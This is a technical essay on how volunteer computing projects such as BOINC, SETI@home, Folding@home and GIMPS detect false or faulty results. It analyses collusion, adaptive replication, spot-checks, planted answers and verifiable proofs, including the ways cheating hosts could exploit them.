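A colluding group is often visible in the voting record because its members agree with each other even when they disagree with everyone else. Canon and colleagues designed a method that uses this pattern. The server groups hosts according to which ones return matching results and treats the largest group as honest. It then estimates how likely each group is to have colluded on a given job. Two matching results from a suspected group count for less than two from hosts that have shown no sign of collusion.

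The server accepts a result only if its estimated probability of being correct, reduced to allow for uncertainty in the estimate, meets a threshold, which was usually 95%. If no result passes, the server issues another instance of the job.

The method also sends each job to one host at a time. When a colluder receives an instance, it can't know whether a partner will later receive the same job. It must either fake the result and risk being the only one to do so, or wait and risk missing the deadline. This stops colluders who fake a job only when they already hold a quorum for it. The drawback is that the instances of a job can no longer run in parallel.

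To test the method, Canon and colleagues simulated 2,000 hosts, using records of when real SETI@home computers had been available and how fast they were. The list of jobs came from another volunteer project, Docking@Home. They compared their method with a BOINC rule that starts with four instances of each job, requires a quorum of three and allows at most ten instances. They ran each of 38 scenarios ten times, normally measuring the first 500,000 jobs.

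When 40% of the hosts always colluded, about 30% of the results accepted under the BOINC rule were wrong. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. If each new result has a 40% chance of being the colluders' fake answer, there is about a 32% chance that the fake reaches three votes before the correct answer does.

The size of a colluding group mattered more than how often it cheated. Canon and colleagues compared groups of different sizes that each made 10% of all returned results false. At one extreme, 10% of the hosts colluded on every job, and at the other, 40% of the hosts colluded on a quarter of the jobs. By the same calculation as before, the small group would outvote the honest hosts on about 0.9% of all jobs, and the large group on nearly 8%. A project that knows only its overall rate of false results therefore can't tell how many of them it will accept.

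The new method kept the share of accepted results that were wrong below 1% in 97% of cases. In 89% of cases it was more accurate than the BOINC rule and also used less computing. It could use less because it sometimes accepted a result after two instances, while the BOINC rule always needed three matching ones.

The method worked less well against groups that colluded only occasionally, because they produced less evidence. Colluders were also harder to detect when they were split into many small groups. When colluders made up 40% of the hosts and were divided into more than five groups, the method was less accurate than the BOINC rule, although it still accepted fewer than 1% wrong results and used far less computing. Groups that were too small could rarely assemble a quorum.

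These results come from simulated cheats whose odds of cheating stayed fixed. A real group could behave honestly for a year, then start to cheat, and the older records would make its members look safer than they were. Canon and colleagues left this problem to future work and suggested periodically resetting the estimates or giving less weight to old observations. The method also assumes that the largest group is honest, which is a serious limitation. If a bug affects the program version that most hosts use, the method will treat the hosts with the bug as the honest group and the others as suspects.

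### When honest computers disagree

A validator also has to avoid rejecting correct results. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, rounding removes each small number and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real computers keep many more digits, but the same effect can change the last few. If the validator required exact equality, it could reject correct results and send out tie-breakers that didn't resolve the disagreement.

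The simplest solution is to accept results that differ by a small margin. SETI@home treated two frequencies as equal if they were within 0.1 hertz, and allowed quantities such as signal power to differ by up to 1%. Korpela and colleagues reported that this mechanism worked well. BOINC leaves each project to write its own comparison function, because only its scientists know how large a difference matters.

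A margin lets small errors through. It may also let a cheat save time by running a less precise version of the calculation, as long as the answer stays within the margin. This would hardly matter for SETI@home, because an error of less than 1% in a signal's power is unlikely to hide the signal. Margins can also make agreement ambiguous. If three hosts report frequencies that are each 0.08 hertz from the next, the middle one agrees with both others, but the highest and lowest differ by 0.16 hertz, so they do not agree. Which hosts receive credit then depends on the result that the validator chooses as canonical.

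Margins do not work for calculations in which small differences grow. In a simulation of moving atoms, a tiny change in one position alters the forces on nearby atoms, which alters their positions at the next step. If a difference of one part in a million billion doubled every 100 steps, it would be as large as the quantity itself after about 5,000 steps. Two sound computers can therefore finish with completely different positions for the same atoms. A margin wide enough to accept both would also accept almost any fake. (Repeated training work can run into similar trouble with rounding.)

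BOINC's solution is homogeneous redundancy, which sends instances of a job only to hosts that should produce identical numbers. *Homogeneous Redundancy* (Taufer, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) presented it as a way to protect the results of molecular simulations run on volunteers' computers. The server divides hosts into classes by hardware and software. Once it has sent a job to a host in one class, it sends further instances only to that class. The validator can then compare the output files byte for byte.

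In 2004 the classes depended on the operating system and the maker of the processor. BOINC later added finer classes that also depend on the processor model, and projects can define their own. Finer classes make identical results more likely, but each contains fewer computers, so a job that starts on an unusual computer may have to wait a long time for a matching one. The server also has to keep jobs for every class ready to send.

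Smaller classes give colluders an advantage, because the project knows only what each host reports about itself. Suppose a group controls 1% of all hosts and makes them all report the same unusual processor type, and honest hosts of that type make up another 4%. The group now has a fifth of the class. With a quorum of two, it can get false results accepted for 10.4% of the jobs that start in that class, or about 0.5% of all jobs. If the server had ignored the classes, the same hosts would have succeeded on only 0.03% of all jobs. Homogeneous redundancy also prevents a project from noticing a fault that affects every processor in a class, because no host outside the class repeats the work.

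Different versions of a program, such as one for graphics chips and one for ordinary processors, may also give valid results that the validator can't compare. BOINC therefore has an option called homogeneous app version, which requires all instances of a job to use the same version. Projects can combine it with homogeneous redundancy. If a new release's output doesn't match the old one's, a project can also tie a job to a version number, so that an update halfway through doesn't cause honest hosts to return results that don't match.

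Matching versions makes bugs harder to find. Suppose that 5% of instances run a version with a bug that always produces the same wrong answer. If the server mixed versions, a quorum of two would accept the wrong answer for about 0.7% of jobs, and the many mismatches would reveal the bug. If it matched versions, every job that started on the faulty version would finish on it, so the project would accept wrong answers for 5% of its jobs without seeing any mismatches.

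Another option is to make the program give identical results on every computer. Anderson cites McIntosh and colleagues, who did this for FORTRAN programs on the major types of computer by carefully choosing compilers, compiler settings and mathematical libraries. A project that does this can compare results exactly and still use any two hosts. But it has to control how every version is built, which leaves less room for faster versions like those SETI@home's volunteers wrote for their own processors and graphics chips.

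## When can a project check a computer less often?

Running every job twice makes sense when a project knows nothing about its hosts. Once a host has returned a hundred results that matched other hosts' results, a second copy of its next job will probably just confirm the first. BOINC's adaptive replication skips most of these second copies, but it also gives a cheat a reason to return correct results at first.

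### How a host earns trust

Under the rule that Anderson described in 2018, the server counts how many replicated jobs in a row a host has completed correctly. While this count, *N*, is below a threshold, the server replicates every job it sends to the host. Above the threshold, it replicates each job with a probability that falls towards zero as *N* grows. If a replicated job fails validation, *N* returns to zero.

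In BOINC release 7.4.23, an older version that the Linux distributor Debian still hosts, the scheduling code in *sched_send.cpp* sets the probability of replicating a job at 1/*N*. Each job starts with one planned instance. When a host above the threshold asks for work, the server draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is greater than 1/*N*, the host does the job alone. Otherwise the server raises the number of instances and the quorum to the project's usual level. A host with an *N* of 20 therefore has about one job in 20 replicated. BOINC's *Job replication* documentation page, which Anderson edited in March 2026, still describes a random decision based on each host's measured error rate but gives no formula.

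The threshold is fairly low. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Computing*, use 10 in their model of BOINC's rule, and World Community Grid used five, according to posts in a forum thread, *Trusted Computer?* (2012). A volunteer in that thread did not understand why the server trusted his computer for some jobs but not for others on the same project. The server probably did this because BOINC keeps a separate count for each pair of host and program version, since some computers are reliable on their CPU but not on their GPU. Separate counts also mean that every host starts at zero with a new release, which is useful if the release has a bug that affects only some machines.

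BOINC's earlier rule used an estimated error rate instead of a run of valid results. In *Scheduling configurations updated*, ignasi (2009) announced in March that GPUGRID, a project at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, would send repeats of failed jobs to "reliable hosts". A colleague explained that these hosts had an error rate below 5%, returned work within 24 hours on average, and made up about a quarter of all hosts. A volunteer then posted BOINC's formula. The estimate started at 10%, and the server multiplied it by 0.95 after each correct replicated result and added ten percentage points after each incorrect one. A new host therefore needed 14 correct results to get below 5%, and another 22 if it then made one mistake.

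Some failures were not the host's fault. GPUGRID sent out a faulty batch of jobs on 21 March, and many crashed before the staff could recall them. One volunteer who lost two jobs this way estimated that his host would need about 28 good results to recover its rating. He suggested leaving recalled batches out of the calculation.

### How much computing it saves

As Anderson describes it, only replicated jobs lengthen a host's run, so *N* grows more and more slowly. The host does an average of 10 jobs to raise *N* by one when *N* is 10, and 40 jobs when *N* is 40. With a threshold of 10, *N* reaches 46 after about 1,000 jobs. By then the server has replicated 46 of the host's jobs, or 4.6%, and it will replicate about 2% of the next ones. After 10,000 jobs, the server has replicated only about 1.4% of all the host's jobs.

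These figures fit the overhead of a few percent that SETI@home reached. According to Korpela and colleagues, the project gradually exempted hosts from replication after several verified results in a row, but still sent them occasional replicated jobs. A host lost its trusted status if its result did not match another host's or contained impossible values, and it had to return several valid results to regain that status. The savings depend on hosts staying with the project, because a host that leaves after ten jobs will have had all of them replicated.

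Projects can also check a result less often if an error in it would do little harm. MilkyWay@home fits models of our galaxy to observations of stars by trying many settings and keeping the best. Travis, one of its administrators, said in *adaptive validation* (2010) that the project would always validate results that improved the search, and would validate the others more or less often depending on the host's error rate. This uses second copies where they matter most, because a false improvement would send later jobs in the wrong direction, while a false "no improvement" usually loses only one candidate. However, a cheat who always reports a mediocre score avoids the strictest check.

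In a thread on Einstein@Home's forum, *Quorum of one?*, a volunteer asked why that project could not also accept single results from reliable hosts, since two such hosts would very rarely disagree. This is a good argument about honest errors but a weaker one about cheating, because you can't tell from a host's record whether its owner will behave the same way in the future.

### Spot-checks with exclusion

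A project can also test hosts with jobs whose answers it already knows. It mixes these spot-checks in with ordinary work, excludes any host that fails one, and discards everything that the host has returned. Luis Sarmenta, a computer scientist, analysed this method in 2001. The share of accepted results that are false is at most about:

*f* / ((1 − *f*) · *q* · *n* · *e*)

Here *f* is the share of hosts that cheat, *q* is the share of jobs that are spot-checks, *n* is the number of jobs each host does, and *e* is about 2.718.

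To derive the formula, suppose each cheat fakes a share *s* of its jobs. Any one job exposes the cheat with probability *qs*, so the cheat survives all *n* jobs with probability (1 − *qs*)^*n*. Honest hosts make up 1 − *f* of the total and are never excluded, so the share of false results is no more than *f*/(1 − *f*) times *s*(1 − *qs*)^*n*. A cheat who raises *s* produces more fakes but is also more likely to lose them all. This bound is largest when *s* is about 1/(*qn*), where the cheat survives with probability about 1/*e*. Substituting these values gives the formula.

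Suppose that 5% of hosts cheat, 10% of jobs are spot-checks and each host does 1,000 jobs. The bound is then 0.05/(0.95 × 0.1 × 1,000 × 2.718), or about 0.02%. Cheats would reach it only by faking about ten of their 1,000 jobs each. A cheat who faked every job would almost certainly fail an early check. With the same share of cheats, a quorum of two would accept false results for about 0.7% of jobs if the fakes matched, and it would use up half of the project's capacity. Spot-checks use up a tenth, plus the work of preparing the known answers.

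The method works only if cheats cannot recognise the spot-checks. If a project reuses a small set of test jobs to save money, participants can easily share a list of them. The formula also leaves out honest mistakes. A host that makes random errors in 0.2% of its results, the average in the XtremLab measurements, has about an 18% chance of failing at least one of 100 spot-checks. If it fails one, the project loses a useful host and all its work. The project could allow each host a second failure, but that would also help cheats.

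### Behaving well first, then cheating

A cheat might try to get around spot-checks by doing 980 jobs honestly and faking the last 20. If the project checks 10% of jobs, all 20 fakes go unnoticed with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, the project discards all 1,000 results. On average, 2.4 fakes per cheat remain, compared with 3.5 if the cheat fakes only ten jobs. The bound still holds because it does not depend on when the fakes occur.

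This protection depends on whether the project can withdraw old results. It can wait until a host has finished all its jobs before using any of the results, or it can repeat the work of a host it excludes. If it uses each result immediately and never withdraws any, it accepts an average of 7.9 of the 20 fakes before a check exposes the cheat.

BOINC's rule offers less protection because it checks trusted hosts less and less often, and a failure only resets the count. If a host with an *N* of 46 returns 20 fakes, there is a 64% chance that none is replicated. If it keeps faking every job, the server accepts an average of 45 fakes before it catches one.

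Reaching that position takes about 1,000 honest jobs, but a cheat who starts sooner can get a much larger share of fakes accepted. With a threshold of 10, the cheat does ten jobs honestly and then starts to fake. The server now replicates one job in ten, so it accepts an average of nine fakes before it catches one. The cheat's count then returns to zero, and the cycle repeats. On average, nine of every 20 results the cheat returns are fakes that the project accepts. If such hosts returned 5% of all results, about 2.3% of the project's accepted results would be false. That is about three times as many as with a quorum of two, and these cheats wouldn't need to cooperate.

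Raising the threshold does not help, because the probability of a check falls in proportion. With a threshold of 100, the cheat has to do 100 jobs honestly but then gets an average of 99 fakes accepted.

In practice, losses could be larger for two reasons. The first is that even when the server replicates a job, a fake result doesn't hurt the cheat's record until another host returns the same job, which may take days. In 2012, World Community Grid allowed 120 jobs a day per processor core. If the second host took two days and the server replicated one job in ten, a cheat could get about 216 fakes per core accepted in that time.

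In the old scheduling code, the function that makes the random draw runs through a host's program versions rather than its individual jobs, which suggests that all the jobs in one delivery share the same outcome. If so, a cheat who collected 20 jobs at a time would have an average of nine deliveries, or 180 fake results, accepted before a check.

A project can limit these losses by setting a minimum check rate. With a threshold of 100 and a check rate that never falls below 10%, the cheat has to do 100 honest jobs for every nine accepted fakes, so about 8% of its results are false instead of 45%. However, the project's overhead can then no longer fall to a few percent. Alternatively, when a host fails a check, the project could repeat the jobs that the host had recently done alone. This would take little extra computing if failures were rare, and it would remove most of the fakes if the project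 had not already acted on them.

The server can also keep a longer history, such as a count of each host's resets. The cheat in the example fails one job in 20 (5%), while even XtremLab hosts with errors typically failed 0.5% or less. The count would soon reveal this pattern, which a project would miss if it looked only at the current run.

### What happens if a cheat can start again?

Excluding a cheat does little good if it can return under a new account. In the formula for spot-checks, *n* must then be the number of jobs that a cheat does under each account, which may be much smaller than the number an honest host does. If cheats still return 5% of all results but change accounts every ten jobs, they can make about 1.8% of accepted results false despite 10% spot-checks. That is almost a hundred times the share when each account did 1,000 jobs. If they used each account only once, the share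 would be about 4.5%, and the checks would be nearly useless.

Adaptive replication handles new accounts better because they start with no trust. A cheat who opens one must complete ten jobs honestly before the server will accept a result without a second copy. A host that has just failed a check must do the same, so banning it achieves nothing unless opening a new account takes more effort than those ten jobs. Projects have good reason to keep sign-up easy, because they want new volunteers to be able to join in a few minutes. A longer trial period is one compromise. Honest volunteers lose nothing, since they still get credit for replicated jobs, but the project has to spend more computing on the extra copies.

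### Combining records with votes

A project can estimate how likely each result is to be correct, which Sarmenta called its credibility, instead of dividing hosts into trusted and untrusted. If 5% of hosts cheat, a result from an unknown host has a credibility of 95%. If the host has passed *k* spot-checks, and the project excludes hosts that fail, the credibility rises to at least 1 − *f*/((1 − *f*) · *k* · *e*), where *f* is the fraction of hosts that cheat and *e* is about 2.718. With *f* at 5%, this is about 99.9% after 20 passed checks.

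Matching results increase credibility. When two unknown hosts agree, the chance that they are both right is 0.95²/(0.95² + 0.05²), or 99.7%, even if all cheats give the same false answer. With three matching results, it exceeds 99.9%. A project that requires 99.9% could therefore accept a single result from a host with 20 passed checks, but would need three matching results from newcomers. *Probabilistic Byzantine Tolerance for Cloud Computing* applies the same principle to rented computers that may fail in any way, including by returning false results. It defines a computer's reputation as one minus its probability of misbehaving, and repeats each task only until the chance of a correct answer is high enough for the application.

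These calculations assume that each host cheats at a constant rate. If every cheating host waits until it has passed 20 checks and then fakes every result, the next result from a host that has just passed 20 checks has a 5% chance of being false, about 50 times the estimate. Credibility therefore works well for identifying faulty hardware and careless cheats, but poorly for identifying cheats who know how the project calculates it.

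### What the reputation studies prove

Christoforou and colleagues studied a system in which a central server, the master, sends each task to several of its most reputable workers. In some rounds, the master audits the answers by doing the task itself. In the others, it accepts the answer for which the workers that returned it have the highest combined reputation. A worker's reputation is the product of two numbers, one for how often it replies and one for how often it returns a correct answer.

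They compared three ways to calculate the truthfulness score. The linear score is roughly the share of audits that the worker has passed. The exponential score falls by a fixed factor each time the master catches the worker cheating, and it never recovers. The third score follows BOINC's rule. It is zero until the worker has passed ten audits in a row, and then 1 − 1/*N*, where *N* is the length of the current run. The table shows all three scores for one worker at four points in its history, with an exponential factor of one half.

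| Worker's record so far | Linear | Exponential | BOINC's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 correct audits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 49 correct audits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 49 correct, then 1 false | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The same, then 10 more correct | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The linear score barely changes when a worker with a long record starts to cheat. BOINC's rule lowers the worker's score at once but restores most of it after ten good results. The exponential score prevents this recovery, but a single hardware fault then permanently lowers an honest worker's score.

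Christoforou and colleagues proved that, for some mixtures of workers, the master will eventually receive the correct answer in every round while auditing as rarely as it is allowed to. For other mixtures, it can do this only by auditing every time. The proofs cover workers that are always honest or always dishonest. The researchers used simulation to study workers that cheat more often when cheating benefits them and less often when it doesn't.

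These results don't show that BOINC's own rule is safe. The master in the study can audit results, so it can identify cheaters with certainty, whereas a BOINC server can only check whether a result agrees with another host's. The master also selects the most reputable workers and can leave the rest idle, but a volunteer project tries to use every computer it can get. Most importantly, the workers in the model don't know that the master keeps reputations, so they can't decide to earn a good one and then exploit it.

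Anderson wrote in 2018 that adaptive replication can keep the rate of accepted errors low "even in the presence of malicious volunteers", but he gave no proof or measurements with the claim. The ten-job cycle described above is a counterexample unless malicious volunteers are rare or the project adds other safeguards. SETI@home's figures from real use measure how much computing the method saved, but not how many false results it let through. A project could measure that by repeating a random sample of accepted jobs on its own computers. If it repeated 3,000 jobs that hosts had done alone and found no false results, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%.

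## Can a false result be caught without repeating the job?

Adaptive replication and spot-checks test some jobs fully and leave the rest untested. For certain kinds of work, a project can instead run a test on every job that takes less computing than repeating it. The project might hide known answers in the data, look for physically impossible results, recalculate one number that took a long search to find, or ask the host for a short mathematical proof.

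### Planted answers

In distributed.net's contest, the server could not tell whether a host had tested a block of keys or thrown it away. Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed, in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, that the organiser of such a search hide a few known answers, called ringers, in each job and credit a host only if it reports all of them. Zandonella (2001) explained the idea in New Scientist with the example of a company hired to find an encryption key.

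Suppose the organiser has a message and its encrypted version, and wants the key that turns one into the other. Before sending out a block of a million keys, the organiser picks ten of them at random as "ringers" and encrypts the message with each. The host receives a list of 11 encrypted messages, ten made with the ringers and one real, and must report any key that produces a message on the list. A host that discards the block finds none of the ringers, and one that tests half the block has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding all ten. Preparing this check takes the organiser ten encryptions, compared with the million needed to repeat the job.

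Ringers are less likely to catch a host that skips only a small part of its block. A host that tests 90% of the keys will find all ten ringers about 35% of the time. A host that knows how many ringers there are can also stop early. After ten matches from a list of 11, the missing key is probably the real one, which is almost certainly in another block, so the host can safely skip the remaining keys. To prevent this, Golle and Mironov proposed varying the number of ringers. The organiser can also pad the list with messages that no key in the block produces.

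In *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, Szajda, Lawson and Owen (2003) showed that a small change in the job can make ringers impractical. If the organiser has only the encrypted message and wants any key that turns it into readable text, each ringer must be a wrong key that happens to produce readable text. Finding such keys may take more computation than giving every job to two hosts.

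Anderson raised a broader objection, telling Biersdorfer that ringers could verify that a computer had done all its work but did not guarantee that its answer was correct. For example, a graphics card with faulty memory might find a strong planted signal and still record the wrong power for a faint real one. A saboteur could also do the whole search and withhold the real answer. In the key search above, the real encrypted message is the only one on every host's list, so anyone who compares two jobs can identify it.

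Anderson still thought the method could help companies that paid for computing time, since they would otherwise have to pay for every extra copy of a job.

### How Folding@home checks a simulation

Folding@home normally gives each job to one host. Its documentation says that, unlike SETI@home's jobs, its own are "processed to completion only once". In 2020 a volunteer asked in *Can I see if my work units cross-validated successfully?* how to find out whether other hosts had confirmed the results, and an administrator replied that there was usually no other host. The same administrator said in *Repeated WU* that the project did not use several computers to remove calculation errors. Folding@home does send out another copy of a job if a host misses a deadline or a run fails. After a failure, the job usually goes to two other hosts. If they also fail, the fault probably lies in how the scientists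 set up the simulation.

Replication would work poorly for Folding@home. Rounding differences grow during a molecular simulation, so the project could only compare results from closely matched hosts. Replication would also slow the project down. The server creates each job from the final state of the previous one, so if two hosts ran every job, the next job would have to wait for the slower host.

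Folding@home identifies each job by its project, run, clone and generation, where the generation is its place in a chain of jobs. A volunteer's log in the forum thread *fah message server reports problem with unit* shows a host finishing generation 158. If one job in 1,000 contained an undetected error, about 15% of chains of that length would contain at least one. Every job after the error would start from an affected state, even if the later hosts worked perfectly. If the project found the error afterwards, it would have to go back to the last good generation and repeat everything since, whereas SETI@home would lose only one job.

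An error in a chain does not always ruin the scientific result. Researchers use many simulations to estimate how a protein usually behaves, so one error that leaves the atoms in a realistic arrangement may matter no more than a slightly different starting point. A graphics card that miscalculates the same force at every step is worse, because it biases the whole simulation in one direction. An invented final state could be worse still, because honest hosts would spend months extending it.

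Folding@home's simulation program, called the core, looks for such problems while it runs. It stops if atoms come too close together or bonds bend to impossible angles. For jobs on graphics chips, it also checks the work on the computer's ordinary processor. In a log posted in the Tom's Hardware forum thread *Folding@Home: THGC Needs You*, the core detected a bad state after 2.2 million of 2.5 million steps. It tried to resume from its last good checkpoint, a saved copy of the simulation, but it had already used up its retries, so it abandoned the job and reported it as faulty. The volunteer wondered whether overclocking was to blame.

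The project has to decide how often to run these checks. Suppose a job takes ten hours, a check takes 30 seconds and 2% of jobs go wrong once. If the core checks only at the end, each failure wastes ten hours, or an average of 12 minutes per job. If it checks every hour and can return to the previous checkpoint, checks and repeated work together take an average of about six minutes per job, mostly for the checks. Checking every six minutes would add 50 minutes to each job.

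In Folding@home, the host also calculates a hash of each file, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. According to a moderator in the forum thread *Folding@Home security practices*, the project verifies a job's data after the download and again after the upload, and discards it if either check fails. These checks catch files damaged in transit, but they do not by themselves catch someone who invents the atoms' positions and then calculates the correct hash of the invented file.

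The server runs further tests before it accepts a result. Another participant in that thread wrote that it occasionally rejected results. Nobody in the thread described the tests, and one participant expected the project to keep the details secret because they would help people forge checksums. Outsiders therefore can't tell how realistic a fake must be to pass.

A server could run a stronger test by recalculating a short stretch of the simulation. If a host returned the complete state of the simulation at two points 1,000 steps apart, the server could start from the earlier state and check whether it reached the later one. At the rate of growth in the earlier example, a rounding difference of one part in a million billion would grow to only about one part in a trillion over those 1,000 steps. For the job in the log, the test would take 0.04% of the original computing. It would catch a host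 that had faked the whole job, but probably not one that had faked a small part of it.

### What did secret code add?

For many years Folding@home kept part of its software secret. Its *FAQ* said this was for scientific integrity, because the whole project would be pointless if people could work out from the source code how to produce bogus results. An older version of its *OpenSource* page said the project released its scientific changes to the simulation software but withheld anything that would help donors cheat on points, which some had already done.

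Secrecy makes forgery harder, especially for someone who only wants a better ranking and has little technical skill. But the program runs on the volunteer's computer, so the volunteer can find anything secret in it. Szajda and colleagues assumed that a capable cheat could take apart and modify any program the organiser sent. Once one person has done this, others can use the altered copy without understanding it. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding weaknesses in the checks before a cheat does.

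Folding@home has since published the code of its client, the program that fetches jobs and returns results. LIMSWiki's *Folding@home* dates the change from a proprietary to an open-source licence to version 8. Folding@home's current *OpenSource* page links to the code for the client and its web interface, and says the project has contributed its changes to the simulation software back to the original projects. It does not list code for the core's checks or the server's tests. Anyone can now see how the client exchanges files with the server, which removes some of the protection that secrecy gave. The project has not released rates of false results from before and after the change, so it is unknown whether publishing the code led to more of them.

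### Results that are hard to find and easy to confirm

The server can test some results directly, so these checks don't need to be secret. Rosetta@home, for example, tries to predict the shape a protein folds into. Its hosts search for shapes with low energy, since a protein's natural shape usually has the lowest energy or close to it. A host may try thousands of shapes before it finds a good one, but the server can calculate the energy of the returned shape once and compare it with the energy the host reported. A cheat who invents a low energy will fail this test unless the returned shape really has that energy, in which case the result is still useful to the project.

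The prime search GIMPS uses the same kind of test for factors. It looks for primes of the form 2^P − 1, called Mersenne primes, and first tries to rule out each candidate by finding a small number that divides it. If a host reports that 47 divides 2²³ − 1, or 8,388,607, the server can confirm this with one division, which gives exactly 178,481. According to Prime-Wiki's *Double check*, the GIMPS server verifies every reported factor.

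A host that reports finding nothing is much harder to check. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* estimates that a candidate has about a 1 in 75 chance of having a factor between 2⁷⁵ and 2⁷⁶. A cheat who skips the search and always reports "no factor" would be right almost 99% of the time. This does little harm at GIMPS because a missed factor only leads to an unnecessary prime test, which will still show that the number is not prime. At a project like Rosetta@home, a host that skips its search might cause the project to miss the best shape, although other hosts may find similar ones.

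Szajda and colleagues combined easy confirmation with ringers to check whether a host had searched properly. Suppose a project wants the shortest route through 50 cities. It first gives 2% of the jobs to two hosts each and compares their answers. It then hides some of the best routes from those jobs in the remaining ones, where a host that does the full search should find them. The project doesn't need to know any answers in advance, and the extra copies add only 2% to the computing. However, the search takes at least twice as long because the second group of jobs must wait for the first.

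The instructions to the host must not reveal the ringers. If the planted routes have lengths of 100, 105 and 112, telling the host to report routes of exactly those lengths reveals them. Asking for the ten shortest routes hides them, but a job with many other short routes may push them out of the top ten. Szajda and colleagues preferred to ask for every route below a fixed length, though the project may then receive more results than it needs.

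### GIMPS and its double-checks

If GIMPS finds no factor of a candidate 2^P − 1, it must run a full primality test. When P is 100 million, the test takes about 100 million successive squarings of numbers with up to 30 million digits. A single error makes every later step wrong, and the server can't detect it from the final answer, which is usually "not prime" anyway.

Until 2018, GIMPS ran the Lucas-Lehmer test twice on every candidate. The server compared the last 64 bits of the two final numbers, and if they differed, it sent the test out again until two results matched. The second test usually came about eight years after the first. To guard against software bugs, each run began by shifting the digits of its starting number by a random amount, so the two runs processed different data but should have reached the same answer. About 1.5% of tests with no serious reported error were wrong,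 as were about half of those in which the program had reported an error.

Robert Gerbicz made the first improvement, which Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking* says he proposed in a forum post in August 2017. It works with a different prime test. For the candidate 2⁷ − 1, or 127, the test starts with 3 and squares it seven times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 127. The remainders are 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124 and 9. The last remainder is always 9 for a Mersenne prime and almost never 9 for other candidates.

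Suppose that the host saves the starting number and every second remainder up to the sixth: 3, 81, 71 and 124. Squaring each saved number twice should give the next, but testing every link separately would repeat all the work. Gerbicz's method multiplies the numbers together and tests all the links at once:

- The product of the first three numbers, 3 × 81 × 71, leaves a remainder of 108. Squaring 108 twice leaves 19.
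- The product of the last three, 81 × 71 × 124, also leaves 19.

The two answers match because squaring a product gives the same result as squaring each number and then multiplying. Two extra squarings were enough to check the original six. If an error had changed 84 to 85 during the test, the two answers would have been 73 and 50, and the host would have detected the error. In a real test with 100 million squarings, a host that saved every 10,000th remainder would need about 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 extra squarings, or 0.02% of the original work.

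GIMPS adopted the new test in 2018 and considers its results more than 99.999% reliable. Before that, the first test had a 1% or 2% chance of missing a prime. But GIMPS still had to double-check every result, because each host ran the Gerbicz check on its own work, and a cheat could report that a test had passed without running it.

### Short proofs of long calculations

GIMPS removed the need for double-checks in 2020 with a method by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak. The host sends a proof with its result, and the project can check the proof with a small fraction of the work needed to repeat the job.

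Suppose a host claims that squaring 3 four times leaves a remainder of 71 after division by 127. It also sends the halfway remainder, 81. This splits the claim into two shorter ones, that two squarings turn 3 into 81 and that two more turn 81 into 71. The server combines these into a single claim about two squarings, using a random number that it picks only after the host has sent its values. If the random number is 5, the server calculates 3⁵ × 81, which leaves 125, and 81⁵ × 71, which leaves 16. Squaring 125 twice also leaves 16, so the claim passes.

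The host must fix its halfway value and result before it learns the random number. A host that knew the number would be 5 could send a false halfway value of 2 and a false result of 18, and the check would pass. In practice, the host derives the number from a hash of the values in the proof, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages. If the host changes a value to suit the number, the number changes too.

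For a long calculation, the host and server repeat this halving. Eight rounds reduce 100 million squarings to 390,625, or about 0.4% of the original. That agrees with GIMPS's September 2020 announcement that checking a proof took less than 0.5% of the work of another test. The host needs more disk space for a test with a proof and uploads several hundred megabytes, compared with a few bytes for most GIMPS jobs.

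GIMPS expected the proofs to nearly double how much it could test in the long run. By April 2021, when it stopped giving out first-time Lucas-Lehmer tests, the proofs had saved tens of thousands of future double-checks. The older results still needed checking. By September 2025, volunteers had tested every candidate with P below about 140 million at least once, but had verified all the results only up to about 80 million. They had just finished checking the candidates below a prime found seven and a half years earlier, which confirmed that it was the 50th Mersenne prime.

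GIMPS overstates the case when it describes these proofs as impossible to fake. In *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme*, Li and Gallot (2022) proved, for a general version of the method, that anyone who could regularly forge proofs could also find a number, other than 1, that leaves a remainder of 1 when raised to a fairly small power. They assumed that such numbers are hard to find, but one is always easy to find. When dividing by 127, for instance, 126 behaves like −1, so its square leaves a remainder of 1.

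In the earlier example, a host could use this to replace 71 with its negative, 56 (127 − 71), and the halfway value of 81 with 46. If the random number is 5, both sides of the check still leave a remainder of 16. The false result passes whenever the random number is odd, and if it is even, the host can try again in the next round. With eight rounds, the forgery would fail only about once in 256 attempts.

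This trick doesn't help someone who wants credit for tests they haven't run, because the host has to compute the true result before it can reverse the sign. A saboteur could still use it to hide a prime, unless the server also checked whether the negative of each result would indicate one. Even that check would not cover everything, because for a Mersenne number, 2 raised to the power P also leaves a remainder of 1, and P is tiny by the standards of the proof.

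PrimeGrid, another volunteer search for primes, uses Li and Gallot's version. Many of its candidates need a test that multiplies by the starting number between some of the squarings, whereas GIMPS relies on an unbroken series of squarings. The server knows where these multiplications occur, so Li and Gallot included them in the combined claim. They reported that the proofs immediately doubled the speed of a search that used hundreds of thousands of computers.

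These savings are possible because every honest computer running the prime test gets exactly the same whole numbers, and because many squarings can be combined into one. Folding@home can't use the same proofs, because its simulations round their numbers at every step and their calculations of the forces between atoms can't be combined in this way.

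## How did credit rules invite cheating, and what changed when credit was worth money?

For years, many BOINC projects based credit on the amount of work a host reported. Replication, planted answers and proofs test whether a result is right, but not whether that reported amount is accurate, so an owner could return correct results and still collect about three times the normal credit by overstating the computer's speed.

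### When hosts stated their own speed

The early BOINC client measured a computer with two short test programs, Whetstone for calculations with fractions and Dhrystone for whole-number work. BOINC's *Computation credit* page defined one credit as a hundredth of a day on a reference computer that scored 1,000 on both. Each host claimed credit by multiplying the processor time it had spent on a job by its own scores. A post in the Einstein@Home thread *How is claimed credit determined?* gives the formula:

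claimed credit = (Whetstone + Dhrystone) × processor seconds / 1,728,000

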